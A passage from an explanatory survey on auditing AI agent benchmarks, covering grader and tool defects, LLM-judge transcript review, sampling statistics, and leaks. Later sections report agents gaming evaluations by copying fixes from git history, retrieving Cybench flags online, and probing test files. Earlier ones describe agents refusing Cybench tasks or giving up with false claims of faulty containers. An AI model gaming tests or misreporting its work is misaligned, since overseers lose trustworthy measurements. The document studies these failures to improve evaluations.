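| DeepSWE (coding) | 106 | Full marks for the reference solution with one block of changes removed | 36 |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 500 | LLM judge rejects a correct paraphrase | 47 |
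| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 500 | LLM judge gives different verdicts on identical input | 72 |
| Agents' Last Exam (varied computer tasks) | 82 | Accepts a wrong submission or rejects a correct one | 27 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | Accepts a damaged submission that breaks a requirement | 6 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | Accepts a damaged submission that breaks a requirement | 3 |

An unexpected pass needs checking by hand. The Terminal-Bench graders accepted 44 of 133 submissions that the researchers had made by cutting or corrupting the reference solution. Ten of the 44 were false passes, but the other 34 still met every requirement of the task, in some cases because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message.

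Running the code can also confirm what a static review reports. For Agents' Last Exam, a language model read about 43,000 lines of grading code and reported 723 problems. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 remained. Counterexamples were then run for 70 findings, confirming 36 and refuting two. One counterexample failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks. In one confirmed defect, the grader for a data-processing task compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to.

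Testing the grader with valid alternative answers reveals false fails, where it rejects a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, in which the task asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If several countries are tied, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one. A grader that compares results with those of a single reference query will reject one of these answers.

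The alternative solutions have to differ from the reference solution in ways that could affect the grade. Yin and colleagues studied language models that write graders and test them on their own solutions. In a task from Django, a web framework, one model's grader rejected valid repairs that edited certain files. The model's own solution edited a different file, so its test passed without revealing the fault. A person who tests a grader only on their own solution can make the same mistake. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) suggests following up by running an agent with the method temporarily named in the instruction, and examining the grader more closely if the agent still fails.

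An auditor can test the submissions themselves with mutation testing, which means breaking one check in the grader and grading the submissions again. If no verdict changes, the submissions don't test that check. Yin and colleagues did this 1,410 times for the tasks they kept, and at least one verdict changed every time.

### Resetting and repeating

Each run should start from the same state. To test this, an auditor can save the initial state, make tool calls that change it, reset the environment, and compare the result with the saved copy. Leftover data can make a task impossible or reveal the answer. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, which left reference results in GPU memory, where the program under test could read them.

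Grading the same submission several times checks whether the verdict is stable. Zhang and colleagues graded each submission three times for 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks and excluded two tasks whose verdicts changed. Yin and colleagues found a Terminal-Bench task whose reference solution sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

### Turning a tool's documentation into a contract

Testing the grader can miss a faulty tool, because the reference solution may depend on the same tool. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore tested tools against their documentation. Their main audit covered 34 tools that are supposed to change something: 19 from tau2-bench, 7 from AgentDojo (a security benchmark), 5 from MM-ToolSandbox (which combines tools with images) and 3 from MedAgentBench.

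For each tool, a person or a language model writes a contract, which is a file of conditions that a program can check. The conditions specify what must be true before a call, what the call should change and what it should leave unchanged, which arguments should affect the result, and how the tool signals success. Conditions taken from documentation include a quotation and line number. A validator confirms that the quoted text appears in the documentation, but it cannot confirm that the writer interpreted the text correctly. MedAgentBench was an exception, because the researchers checked its code by hand.

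Simulated environments leave things out on purpose, so the audit needs a rule for separating simplifications from defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a simplification as harmless only if it is documented somewhere the agent can read, which excludes comments in the source code.

The tau2-bench tool `refuel_data`, which adds mobile data to a phone line, shows how the method works:

1. **Documentation.** The tool's docstring, the description inside its code, includes the requirement "Line status must be Active" and lists an error for failed checks.
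2. **Contract.** The writer turns this into a condition: before the call, the chosen line must have the status "Active". Otherwise the tool must raise an error and change nothing.
3. **Probe.** A program searches the environment's data for a case that breaks the condition. It finds line L1009, which belongs to customer C1003 and is suspended.
4. **Call.** In a fresh environment, the program saves the state, requests 40 GB for that line, and saves the state again.
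5. **Comparison.** The tool raised no error. The line's added data rose from 0 to 40 GB, a draft bill for $80 appeared, and the tool returned a success message. The call therefore violated the contract.

The code that should enforce the rule is still in the file, but it is commented out, so it never runs.

The benchmark has this defect even though its developers tested both the tools and the tasks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they used a language model to write the tools and their unit tests, then refined the code by hand until every test passed. They also checked automatically that each telecom task's reference solution solves it, and that the task stays unsolved until every step is complete. But no reference solution refuels an inactive line, so this check could not reveal the missing rule.

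### Six classes of tool defect

Bellibatlu and colleagues define each class by comparing the state before a call, the state after it, the arguments and the returned result.

| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool signals success, but the promised change is absent | MedAgentBench confirms a write that never happens |
| Unenforced precondition | A required condition is false, but the tool raises no error or changes the state anyway | tau2-bench adds data to a suspended line |
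| Ignored argument | Changing an argument that should matter has no effect on the resulting state | AgentDojo's car-rental tool puts the end time in its success message but doesn't store it |
| Partial effect | The tool makes some of the promised changes but not others | tau2-bench cancels a flight reservation without releasing the seats |
| Invariant break | A rule that should always hold is false after a series of permitted calls | None found |
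| Reset leak | The state after a reset differs from the initial state | None found |

The main audit confirmed seven tool defects and one grader fault. It provides no real evidence about reset leaks, because the researchers' software rebuilt the environment instead of using a reset function in the tools.

### The medical record that never changes

MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated hospital record system. Half of its 300 tasks ask for information, and the other half involve actions such as ordering a test. The agent reads records with GET requests and writes them with POST requests. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) discloses that only GET requests reach the server. The server takes about 90 seconds to start, and blocking writes avoids restarting it for every task. When an agent sends a POST request, the harness checks only that the contents are valid JSON, then replies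 "POST request accepted and executed successfully".

The agent never sees the disclosure, so by Bellibatlu and colleagues' rule the defect is the false confirmation, not the missing write. The grader never checks whether the new record exists. It looks for the confirmation in the transcript and then checks the contents of the request. For 60 of the 150 action tasks, it uses only the transcript. For the other 90, it also reads stored records, but it still grades the write from the transcript.

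Jiang and colleagues report that 12 models had success rates from 0% to 71.33% on action tasks. These rates measure whether the agent composed the expected request, a useful skill, but they do not show that any agent changed a record.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, an overlapping team (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined the consequences by running two small open-weight models on MedAgentBench, for 1,000 runs in total. The agents sent 189 service requests, such as referrals, but none were on the server afterwards. The researchers then sent an identical request directly to the server at two addresses. The server created the order at one address and rejected the request as an error at the other. In the benchmark, an agent that uses the wrong address still receives the success message, so it has no reason to try again.

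None of the 251 passing runs used an address that the server would reject, so the study doesn't show that this fault caused false passes. The researchers recommend returning the server's real refusals to the agent, which wouldn't require a restart because a refused request changes nothing.

### What running the tools added to scanning the code

Bellibatlu and colleagues also compared execution with a static scanner that applies five fixed rules. One rule looks for checks that are commented out, and another for arguments that appear only in messages. Across 49 tools, the scanner raised 23 flags, of which 14 were at confirmed defect sites and nine were false, a precision of 61%. It found 14 of the 17 confirmed sites, a recall of 82%. These figures probably overstate the scanner's accuracy, because the researchers based several rules on defects they already knew about.

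Running the code mostly confirmed defects the researchers already knew about. They had discovered seven of the main audit's eight findings by reading code and one with the scanner. They ran a better test on 12 more AgentDojo tools, which they selected before auditing any of them. This revealed a defect that nobody had suspected and the scanner had missed. According to its documentation, the tool `cancel_calendar_event` makes an event "no longer appear in the calendar". The tool marks the event as canceled, but the tools that list events ignore the mark and still show it.

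The researchers tried to test all 25 AgentDojo tools that change something. At least five did not match their documentation, and a fault in the checker prevented tests of three others.

To measure how much the checker misses, the researchers inserted 51 artificial defects into real tools. The checker caught 11 and missed 33, and the other seven could not be scored. For 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a relevant condition, but no probe made the altered tool behave differently. Some of these alterations may have had no effect on behavior. Only two misses happened because the contract lacked a condition.

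The main weakness was therefore the choice of inputs. On tau2-bench, 96 of 180 condition checks could not be tested because no probe reached the relevant state. The contracts were more consistent. Two sets, both written by sessions of the same family of language models, agreed on 98 of 99 comparisons, though this doesn't show that people would interpret the documentation the same way.

All 25 of the checker's flags on artificial defects were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects. In one of those two, a call set a reservation's baggage counts to their existing values. Because nothing changed, the checker reported that the tool had ignored its arguments.

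### Defects that no reference solution reaches

The two confirmed tau2-bench tool defects could affect many scores. The refueling defect could affect 1,135 of the 2,285 generated telecom tasks, although the benchmark's paper uses only 114 of the generated tasks. The seat defect could affect all 50 airline tasks because the airline grader compares the whole database with the expected one. However, no reference solution reaches either defect, and replaying ten of them, five for each defect, changed no verdicts.

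To reach the refueling defect, they then constructed trajectories from the 1,120 telecom tasks whose reference solution refuels a line, adding steps to suspend the line beforehand and resume it afterwards. According to the documentation, refueling a suspended line should fail. The original grader gave full marks on all 1,120 tasks. With the tool repaired, the refueling failed, and the same grader marked all 1,120 as failed.

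The number of verdicts a repair changes depends on the constructed path. Without the step that resumes the line, the repair changed only 312 verdicts, because the suspended line made the other 808 tasks fail with or without the repair. On six constructed airline trajectories, repairing the seat defect changed no verdicts, because the extra booking already made the database differ from the expected one.

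The researchers built one trajectory for every suitable task, so the 1,120 false passes are not a count of affected scores. Real agents may rarely suspend a line before refueling it. But the experiment shows that the grader can pass a run that does this, which replaying the reference solutions does not reveal. Agent runs that refuel only active lines would not reveal it either, so clean runs do not show that a benchmark is sound. The static scanner flagged the commented-out check but could not show whether the grader would pass an agent that broke the rule.

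## Reading recorded agent runs

Only records of real runs show how often agents encounter a defect, and these records can be very long. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations that use 100 million to 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per task. Auditors therefore read some runs themselves and leave the rest to an LLM judge, a language model that classifies each run against a written rubric.

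Two guides from 2026 describe how to read recorded agent runs. Kirgis and colleagues give four principles, and *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) gives a more detailed sequence. Several people worked on both guides, which complement each other.

| Order of work | Principle in Kirgis and colleagues | Step in Dubois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State the question | 1. Define a validity target | 1. Define the purpose |
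| Check that the records are complete | 2. Confirm that the essential pieces are present | 2. Prepare a database |
| Choose runs | None | 3. Explore the logs |
| Read a few by hand and narrow the question | 3. Get reliable, human-validated labels | 3. Explore the logs; 4. Refine the question |
| Write a rubric | 3, continued | 5. Develop a scanner |
| Apply it with an LLM judge | 3, continued | 5, continued |
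| Check the judge's labels against people's | 3, continued | 6. Validate the scanner |
| Compare passes with fails | 4. Quantify the link between labels and outcomes | 7. Use the results |

Dubois and colleagues illustrate their steps with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity challenges in which the agent must find hidden text called a flag. Scores were lower than they expected, and they wanted to know whether something other than a lack of skill was the cause.

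### Stating the question and checking the records

"Why did the agent fail?" is too broad for a judge to answer consistently. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding what the analysis should establish: whether the score reflects the agent's capability, whether that capability would carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. A search for benchmark defects addresses the first question.

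The purpose also determines which mistakes matter. If people will check every reported defect, a false alarm wastes some of their reading time, but a missed defect may never be found. Both kinds of mistake distort an estimate of how common a defect is.

Next, the auditor checks that each record contains everything needed to answer the question. To find defects, the auditor usually needs all the instructions, the tool results and error messages, the reason the run stopped, the submission, and the grader's input and decision. Missing context is the most common obstacle, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

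An auditor needs to read the scaffold's prompt as well as the benchmark's task text, because the two can conflict. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) notes that AssistantBench, a web-search benchmark, instructs agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but in one evaluation the scaffold's prompt encouraged them to return as much context as possible. An auditor who saw only the benchmark's instruction would blame the agent for ignoring it.

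Some records don't contain enough information to reach a verdict. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks of web and desktop tasks. They chose only runs with published reasoning, actions and screenshots, but still had to label five "unclear".

Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs from their Cybench data. This makes sense when studying how agents behave, but an auditor looking for defects should read some of those runs before discarding any, because a crash may be the only sign of a broken environment.

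### Choosing which runs to read

Kirgis and colleagues began their audit of τ-Bench Airline with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks where more capable agents failed more often. Dubois and colleagues suggest several other starting points. An audit is more likely to find certain kinds of defect depending on where it starts.

| Runs to read first | What they tend to reveal | Innocent explanation |
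|---|---|---|
| Tasks that almost no agent solves | Impossible tasks; graders that reject correct work | The task is hard |
| Tasks where stronger agents do worse | Wrong answer keys; graders that reject solutions the author did not foresee | Chance, or a stronger model that refuses the task |
| Surprisingly short passes | Leaked answers, shortcuts, weak graders | The agent was efficient |
| Runs with tool errors, or that hit a limit | Missing programs, broken tools, too little time or memory | The agent made the error or worked slowly |
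| Tasks whose verdict varies between attempts | Unstable graders or environments | The agent itself is inconsistent |
| A random sample | How common a defect is | None, but rare defects may not appear |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides some evidence for starting with rarely solved tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of repairs after which the pass rate on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%. Agents had often produced valid solutions that the graders rejected. A strict 5% pass-rate cutoff could have missed some of these tasks.

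Spreading the sample across agents also helps, because one agent's habits can hide a defect or make it look more common than it is. Dong and colleagues shuffled the runs within each group, then picked runs from different agents in turn or, for the desktop benchmark, from different kinds of application.

### Why passes need reading too

A sample of failed runs can't contain a false pass. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their audit, which covered only failed runs. Failed runs are still a natural place to start, since someone usually wants to know why the score is low.

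Mohl and colleagues give an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The task was to run three programs in order and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. The agent found the labels in the plotting program's code without running any of the three programs, and its answer would look the same as one from an agent that had run them all.

A fault in the scaffold can also inflate scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found, by analyzing logs after the evaluation, that a scaffold in τ-bench's official repository included real benchmark tasks among the worked examples it gave the agent. The paper dropped that agent's results.

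In coding benchmarks, an auditor can also test the code from a passing run. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system in which one language-model agent examines a passing run and writes new tests to demonstrate any faults in the code. A second agent compares those tests with the task's instructions and decides which to keep. Without this check, the audit could penalize code for not meeting requirements that the task never stated.

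### Reading by hand and narrowing the question

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some runs in full, and only the beginning and end of others to cover more runs. When a search finds a suspicious moment, the five or so turns on either side are often more useful than the whole record. The reader should note each pattern and where it occurred, because these notes become the examples in the rubric.

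In the low-scoring Cybench runs, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway through. To see how common this was, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading the results showed that models refuse in many ways, often without using any of those words. They narrowed their question from whether the evaluation had worked to how often agents refused the task.

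A refusal can make a score an inaccurate measure of what the agent can do, even though it is not a benchmark defect. The same procedure works for defects, with a different label.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric should turn a vague idea into conditions that a judge can check one at a time. Kirgis and colleagues' rubric for τ-Bench Airline has the judge work through four questions about each run:

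1. Did the grader mark the run as a fail?
2. Did the agent follow the written policy, allowing for minor deviations where the policy is ambiguous?
3. Did it reasonably do what the user asked?
4. Does the answer key conflict with the policy or with the data the agent received, or does it accept only one of several reasonable readings of the request?

The judge stops at the first "no" and reports a benchmark fault only if all four answers are "yes". It must also cite evidence from the run. Because of the first question, this rubric can find only false fails, so an auditor would need a separate rubric to find false passes.

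Mohl and colleagues instead rate severity from 0 to 3. A run scores 0 if there is no evidence of a fault, 1 if the evidence is ambiguous, 2 if the fault is clear but doesn't seem to affect the evaluation's validity, and 3 if the fault affects whether runs pass. Scores of 2 and 3 correspond roughly to a defect that a run reaches and one that changes the verdict.

Transluce, the research organization that makes the analysis tool Docent, warns users that judges interpret rubrics literally. The rubric therefore needs to define every category and include examples of what does and does not belong in it. Dubois and colleagues also suggest an "other" category for unanticipated cases. They recommend having the judge write its explanation before its label and quote the relevant passage, since judges sometimes report things that are not in the record.

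Judging a run also requires knowledge of how the benchmark is supposed to work. CORE-Bench leaves out some Python packages because installing them is part of the task, but one judge in Mohl and colleagues' study often reported this as a tool failure. In a tau2-bench conversation, the customer-service agent told the customer which order contained a tablet, and the same judge reported this as a leaked answer. The other judge correctly identified this as the normal way for customers to get order numbers.

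### Applying the rubric and checking the labels

For Cybench, Dubois and colleagues defined four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without openly refusing) and critical refusal (refusing persistently and never attempting the task). They had the judge read whole runs because an agent might refuse at first and comply later. For other questions, such as whether a tool call timed out, a judge can read only the relevant messages.

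They tried the judge on ten runs, then on ten more. It sometimes began working on the cybersecurity challenge instead of classifying the run, so they rewrote the prompt to make the judge's role clearer.

To validate the judge, one researcher labeled a set of runs by hand, which the researchers considered sufficient because refusals are fairly easy to recognize. The judge agreed with 99.0% of these labels. On the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998 out of 1. The guide is inconsistent about the number of runs (400 or 1,247) and the model used as the judge (GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4).

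The review also found agents that gave up early, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or the container was faulty. Dubois and colleagues added these cases to the definition of indirect refusal and reran the judge on the validation set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a stricter test whenever possible, with held-out runs that were not used to write the rubric.

An auditor looking for defects should also be wary of that change to the definition. An agent that reports a faulty container may be right, and labeling the run a refusal would hide evidence of the defect. A separate label for such claims would let someone check them against the environment.

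People who check a judge's labels should label the runs themselves before seeing its answers. In Dong and colleagues' audit, two language models labeled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then independently labeled all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' labels. Checking runs on which the models agree matters because both models can make the same mistake. Mohl and colleagues let their reviewers see the judges' output for the final test, which may have pulled the human labels toward the judges'.

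People must also check runs that the judge did not flag, or they can't find what it missed. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 500 runs. People read 25 of the flagged runs and find 15 with defects, then read 25 of the other 450 and find one. Each flagged run they read stands for two runs, and each unflagged one stands for 18. The estimated total is 15 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 48 defective runs, or 9.6% of the 500. Dividing the 16 defective runs found by the 50 runs read would give 32%. The judge's estimated recall is 30/48, or about 63%, but this depends heavily on the one defective run found in the unflagged sample. Mohl and colleagues used this kind of weighting, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged runs per benchmark.

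Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the validation whenever the judge's model changes, even if the rubric stays the same.

### Comparing passes with fails

Once the labels are reliable, the auditor counts how often each one occurs in passing and failing runs. If agents found a leaked answer almost only in runs that failed, the leak inflated the score very little. If a label meant to capture causes of failure is more common in passing runs, Kirgis and colleagues suggest checking the rubric, then looking for another fault in the benchmark.

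Suppose an audit covers 100 passing runs and 100 failing runs, and a required program was missing in 10 of the passing runs and 40 of the failing ones. Runs with the missing program passed 20% of the time (10 of 50), and the others passed 60% of the time (90 of 150). The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or one third.

This doesn't prove that the missing program caused the failures, because harder tasks may also need more programs. Statistical models can adjust for the task and the agent, but Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment, which here would mean installing the program and running the agents again.

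### How many runs to read

Suppose a defect shows up in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance that a single run does not show it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* independent runs shows it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Rounded up, this is 29 runs if the defect appears in 10% of runs, 99 for 3% and 299 for 1%. For small *p*, the number is close to 3/*p*.

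The formula assumes that the reader, human or machine, recognizes every case. If the reader recognizes only a fraction *s* of them, *p* × *s* replaces *p*.

| Share of runs showing the defect | Reader catches every case | Reader catches 80% | Reader catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 3% | 99 | 124 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

Mohl and colleagues use the same calculation and aim to rule out rates above 5%, which takes about 75 runs with human readers and 120 with a judge. They also say that 99 and 199 runs are enough for a rate of 2.5%, but those numbers are correct for a rate of 3%. A rate of 2.5% requires 119 runs, or 239 if the reader misses half the cases.

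Repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Suppose one task in a benchmark of 100 is defective and every run of it shows the fault, so the defect appears in 1% of all runs. An auditor who reads ten runs of each of 30 randomly chosen tasks has only a 30% chance of including the defective task. Reading three runs of each of the 100 tasks is the same number of runs, 300, and is certain to include it. Mohl and colleagues expect the independence assumption to have only a modest effect in most cases, but it matters a great deal for defects confined to a few tasks.

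The formula also doesn't help find a defect that the tested agents never trigger. When Mohl and colleagues gave agents the reference solution, the agents often ignored it and tried to do the task honestly, even when they then failed. Finding no cases in 299 independent runs is good evidence that the defect shows up in less than 1% of these agents' runs, but a different agent might exploit it every time. Mohl and colleagues therefore suggest also running agents designed to look for shortcuts.

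Measuring a rate takes more runs than finding one case. About 200 runs are enough to estimate a rate below 10% to within five percentage points. Measuring a judge's recall is even harder. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed cases, and if 10% of runs contain one, people would have to read about 1,000 runs to collect them.

### Docent and Inspect Scout

In the current version of Docent, described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a database query first selects runs, such as those on tasks that a newer model failed and an older one passed. A language model then reads each selected run and answers a question about it, and another step can group the answers by cause. Users can choose to approve each reading step before it runs. Transluce used this approach to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench.

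Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs built with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "scanners", functions that each search a run for one thing using a fixed text pattern or a language model. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools. Scout can also import records from other logging systems and compare a scanner's results with human labels, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

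Searching a run for fixed patterns takes little compute and works well for standard messages such as "command not found". Deciding whether the missing command was the benchmark's fault usually requires a language model or a person.

Evaluation organizations already use such tools. METR's *Running scans* documents how to run Scout scanners on METR's own evaluation platform. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too many runs to search for cheating by hand, so it built a review system on Inspect, the evaluation framework that Scout extends.

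### Whether better benchmarks would make this unnecessary

Most of the faults that auditors find in runs are faults in the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory that developers should build better benchmarks instead of reading records afterwards, but doubt that this can work in practice. As tasks get longer and agents have more freedom, even careful developers can't foresee every valid solution or shortcut.

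Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a good test of this argument because, before release, its developers had used human review, checks by language models and attempts to exploit the graders. Buchanan and colleagues report that 28 of its 89 tasks still needed repair. In 12 of them, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or website, had changed after release.

This shows that review before release isn't enough, but it doesn't show that reading runs is always the remedy. The audit also used reports from users and reruns of the reference solutions, and the reruns were the more dependable way to detect outside changes. The case for reading runs is stronger for the five tasks whose graders had been rejecting valid solutions, because a reference solution that passes can't reveal that the grader rejects a different approach. An agent's run can reveal this if the agent takes that approach.

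Kirgis and colleagues argue that having a model read a run costs less than producing another, because a judge has to process the record only a few times, while an agent processes its growing context at every step. They are answering the objection that an evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more from additional runs. More runs would make the pass rate more precise, but they would not correct it if the grader is wrong.

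## Undeserved passes and unsealed test environments

Leaked answers and weak tests usually raise scores, so most evidence of these defects is in passing runs. Since 2025, auditors reading those runs have found agents copying answers that the benchmark's developers thought were inaccessible, and submitting work that passes every test but violates the task's instructions.

### Later repository history in SWE-bench

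Each SWE-bench task gives the agent a copy of a software project as it stood just before its developers fixed a bug. The copy includes the project's history, which git stores as a series of saved changes called commits. Earlier commits are fair to use, since a human developer would consult them too. But the developers' fix, which serves as the reference solution, is a later commit.

The scripts that build the environment download the project with its full history, return the files to the starting point and remove the link to the online original. The files then contain only the old code, but later commits can remain in git's records. CAISI reports that in 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered agents searching those records for information about later changes to the code. SWE-bench's maintainers then removed the later commits from the environments.

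An engineer at the research group Epoch AI had already spotted the leak in July 2025 while reading the build scripts to make the environments smaller. The engineer noted that a "sophisticated cheating model" could in theory reach the later commits, but thought this was "unlikely to be a problem currently" and might become one with future models. The engineer was right that the tasks were exposed but underestimated how soon agents would reach the leak, which nobody could have learned from the scripts.

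The effect on scores seems to have been small at the time. CAISI searched the runs of five models on 498 tasks and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at some later commits, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. OpenAI's o3 had read the fix in two passing runs by looking up a newer version of the code online.

SWE-bench (2025) compared the submissions on its leaderboards with the reference solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of a submission's answers contained the reference code word for word, and no normal submission exceeded 13%. One submission appeared to match 79% of the time because the uploaded file mistakenly included answers to 1,736 tasks outside SWE-bench Verified. Only 16 of its 500 graded answers matched. This check would catch an agent that copied fixes wholesale, but not one that read the fix and wrote its own version. A one-line repair may also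 match by coincidence.

The same kind of leak turned up in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks from Scale AI, and by then agents were using it more often. A talk summary from AI Engineer (2026) reports attempts to recover the fix from git history in 25% of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, 18% with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1% with Gemini models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, audited 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 and found that 57% had looked up the fix online and 9% had taken it from git history. These rates come from different harnesses, so they don't establish a trend, but they show that the 2025 rates were of little use for predicting what later models would do.

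### Answers on the open internet

Cybench's challenges come from past hacking competitions, and many competitors have posted their solutions online. CAISI gave its review tool the known solutions so that the tool could recognize them in a run. The tool found four passing runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the agent had retrieved a flag or a walkthrough from the web. It found no such runs by the other models. The four runs were 0.3% of the logs, which CAISI presents as a lower bound.

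CAISI also found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file inside the environment. A file review could have caught it. The online solutions are harder to find in advance because they are on other people's websites and the task files contain no error.

Later audits of Cybench found much higher rates of cheating. The Meerkat study (2026) found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%, across four models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found it in 78 of 210 passes, or 37.1%. The researchers ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty challenges and gave the agents web search tools. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every run, and people settled the remaining disputes. Only one model never cheated, and it passed no challenges in runs without a warning against cheating.

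Kouremetis and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap. They also counted agents that searched their own environment for the flag, and their prompt didn't warn against cheating, while other evaluators' default prompts may discourage it. The denominators also differ, since CAISI's percentage is a share of all logs and the other two are shares of passes. A run counts as a "cheated pass" if it contains any sign of cheating, whether or not the search supplied the answer, so the leak may not have changed the verdict in some of the 78 runs.

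The researchers repeated the experiment with two warnings in the prompt.

| Instruction about cheating | Passes | No sign of cheating | Signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 132 | 78 |
| Solve the challenge legitimately | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 185 | 174 | 11 |

The middle row leaves out one model whose runs were invalid. Even so, clean passes rose from 132 to 174, which suggests that agents could have solved many of the challenges they had looked up. An auditor who subtracts every suspicious pass will therefore understate what the agents can do. The warnings did not remove the defect, and under the stricter warning, the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's own files.

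The harness gave these agents a search tool with no warning or rule restricting its use, so it is debatable whether they cheated. CAISI does not limit the term "cheating" to cases where a model breaks an explicit rule. The open connection is a benchmark defect either way, because the score no longer measures hacking skill. Explicit rules don't reliably prevent attempts to cheat, either. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in a UK AISI study tried to get around the rules of its cybersecurity tasks.

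Web browsing benchmarks have the same problem, but their agents can't be disconnected from the internet. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that web agents had navigated to benchmark datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. CAISI reports that when Scale AI blocked the site, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

A more recent case involves BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected two BrowseComp scores after an improved detection system flagged more runs with unintended solutions. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it blocked the leaking pages and reran 11 flagged problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score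 fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning is the fairer method because the single agent might also have solved some of its three problems legitimately, in which case its corrected score is slightly too low.

### The share of undeserved passes across model generations

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audits 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. It calls a pass "unearned" if the solution does not reflect the capability the task is meant to test. An unearned pass is also a "violation" if the record shows that the agent knowingly used a concrete way around the task and thereby affected or tried to affect its grade.

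A program first marks suspicious events in each run, such as access to git history or outside websites. A language model then labels the run, and a second one argues against the label. If they disagree, another model decides. A pass counts as legitimate unless a model finds evidence against it.

Luo and colleagues compared models on tasks that all the models in the comparison had passed. The table shows the results for SWE-bench Pro. A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it contains one, so the percentages are higher than the share of individual runs with violations would be.

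| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The rise is consistent with more capable agents finding leaks that earlier ones overlooked. GPT-5.6 Sol committed a violation on 70 tasks where GPT-5.1 did not, while the reverse happened on one task. Most of the later drop came from a decline in agents taking fixes from git history. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 84 cases across the five benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra did it in one.

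The drop is harder to interpret. When a model stops exploiting a task and fails it instead, the task disappears from the comparison, which makes the model look more honest. To check for this, Luo and colleagues looked only at the 36 tasks Fable 5.1 passed. Fable 5 had violations on 24 of them, or 67%, so the change in tasks explains little of the fall to 11%. Differences in the test environments might explain more, because the researchers used existing runs and did not give all models equal access to git history or the internet. They therefore don't attribute the drop to better alignment, and it doesn't establish that the benchmark is now sound.

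Some unearned passes involve no evident exploit. In MCP Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, an agent fetched a web page and received only the opening lines, then claimed that the article confirmed its answer. In another benchmark, an agent wrote the seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. Both agents got full credit. Luo and colleagues attribute these passes to weak graders, because the records don't show that the agents intended to deceive the graders.

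### Repairs that close one route and leave another

Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks and ran agents on them again. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the agent had copied the fix from git history. The task's configuration file also named the commit that contained the fix, but in a field that the harness never executes. A reviewer working from the files might have deleted that field and thought the leak was closed. The effective repair was to remove the commit from the environment the agent uses.

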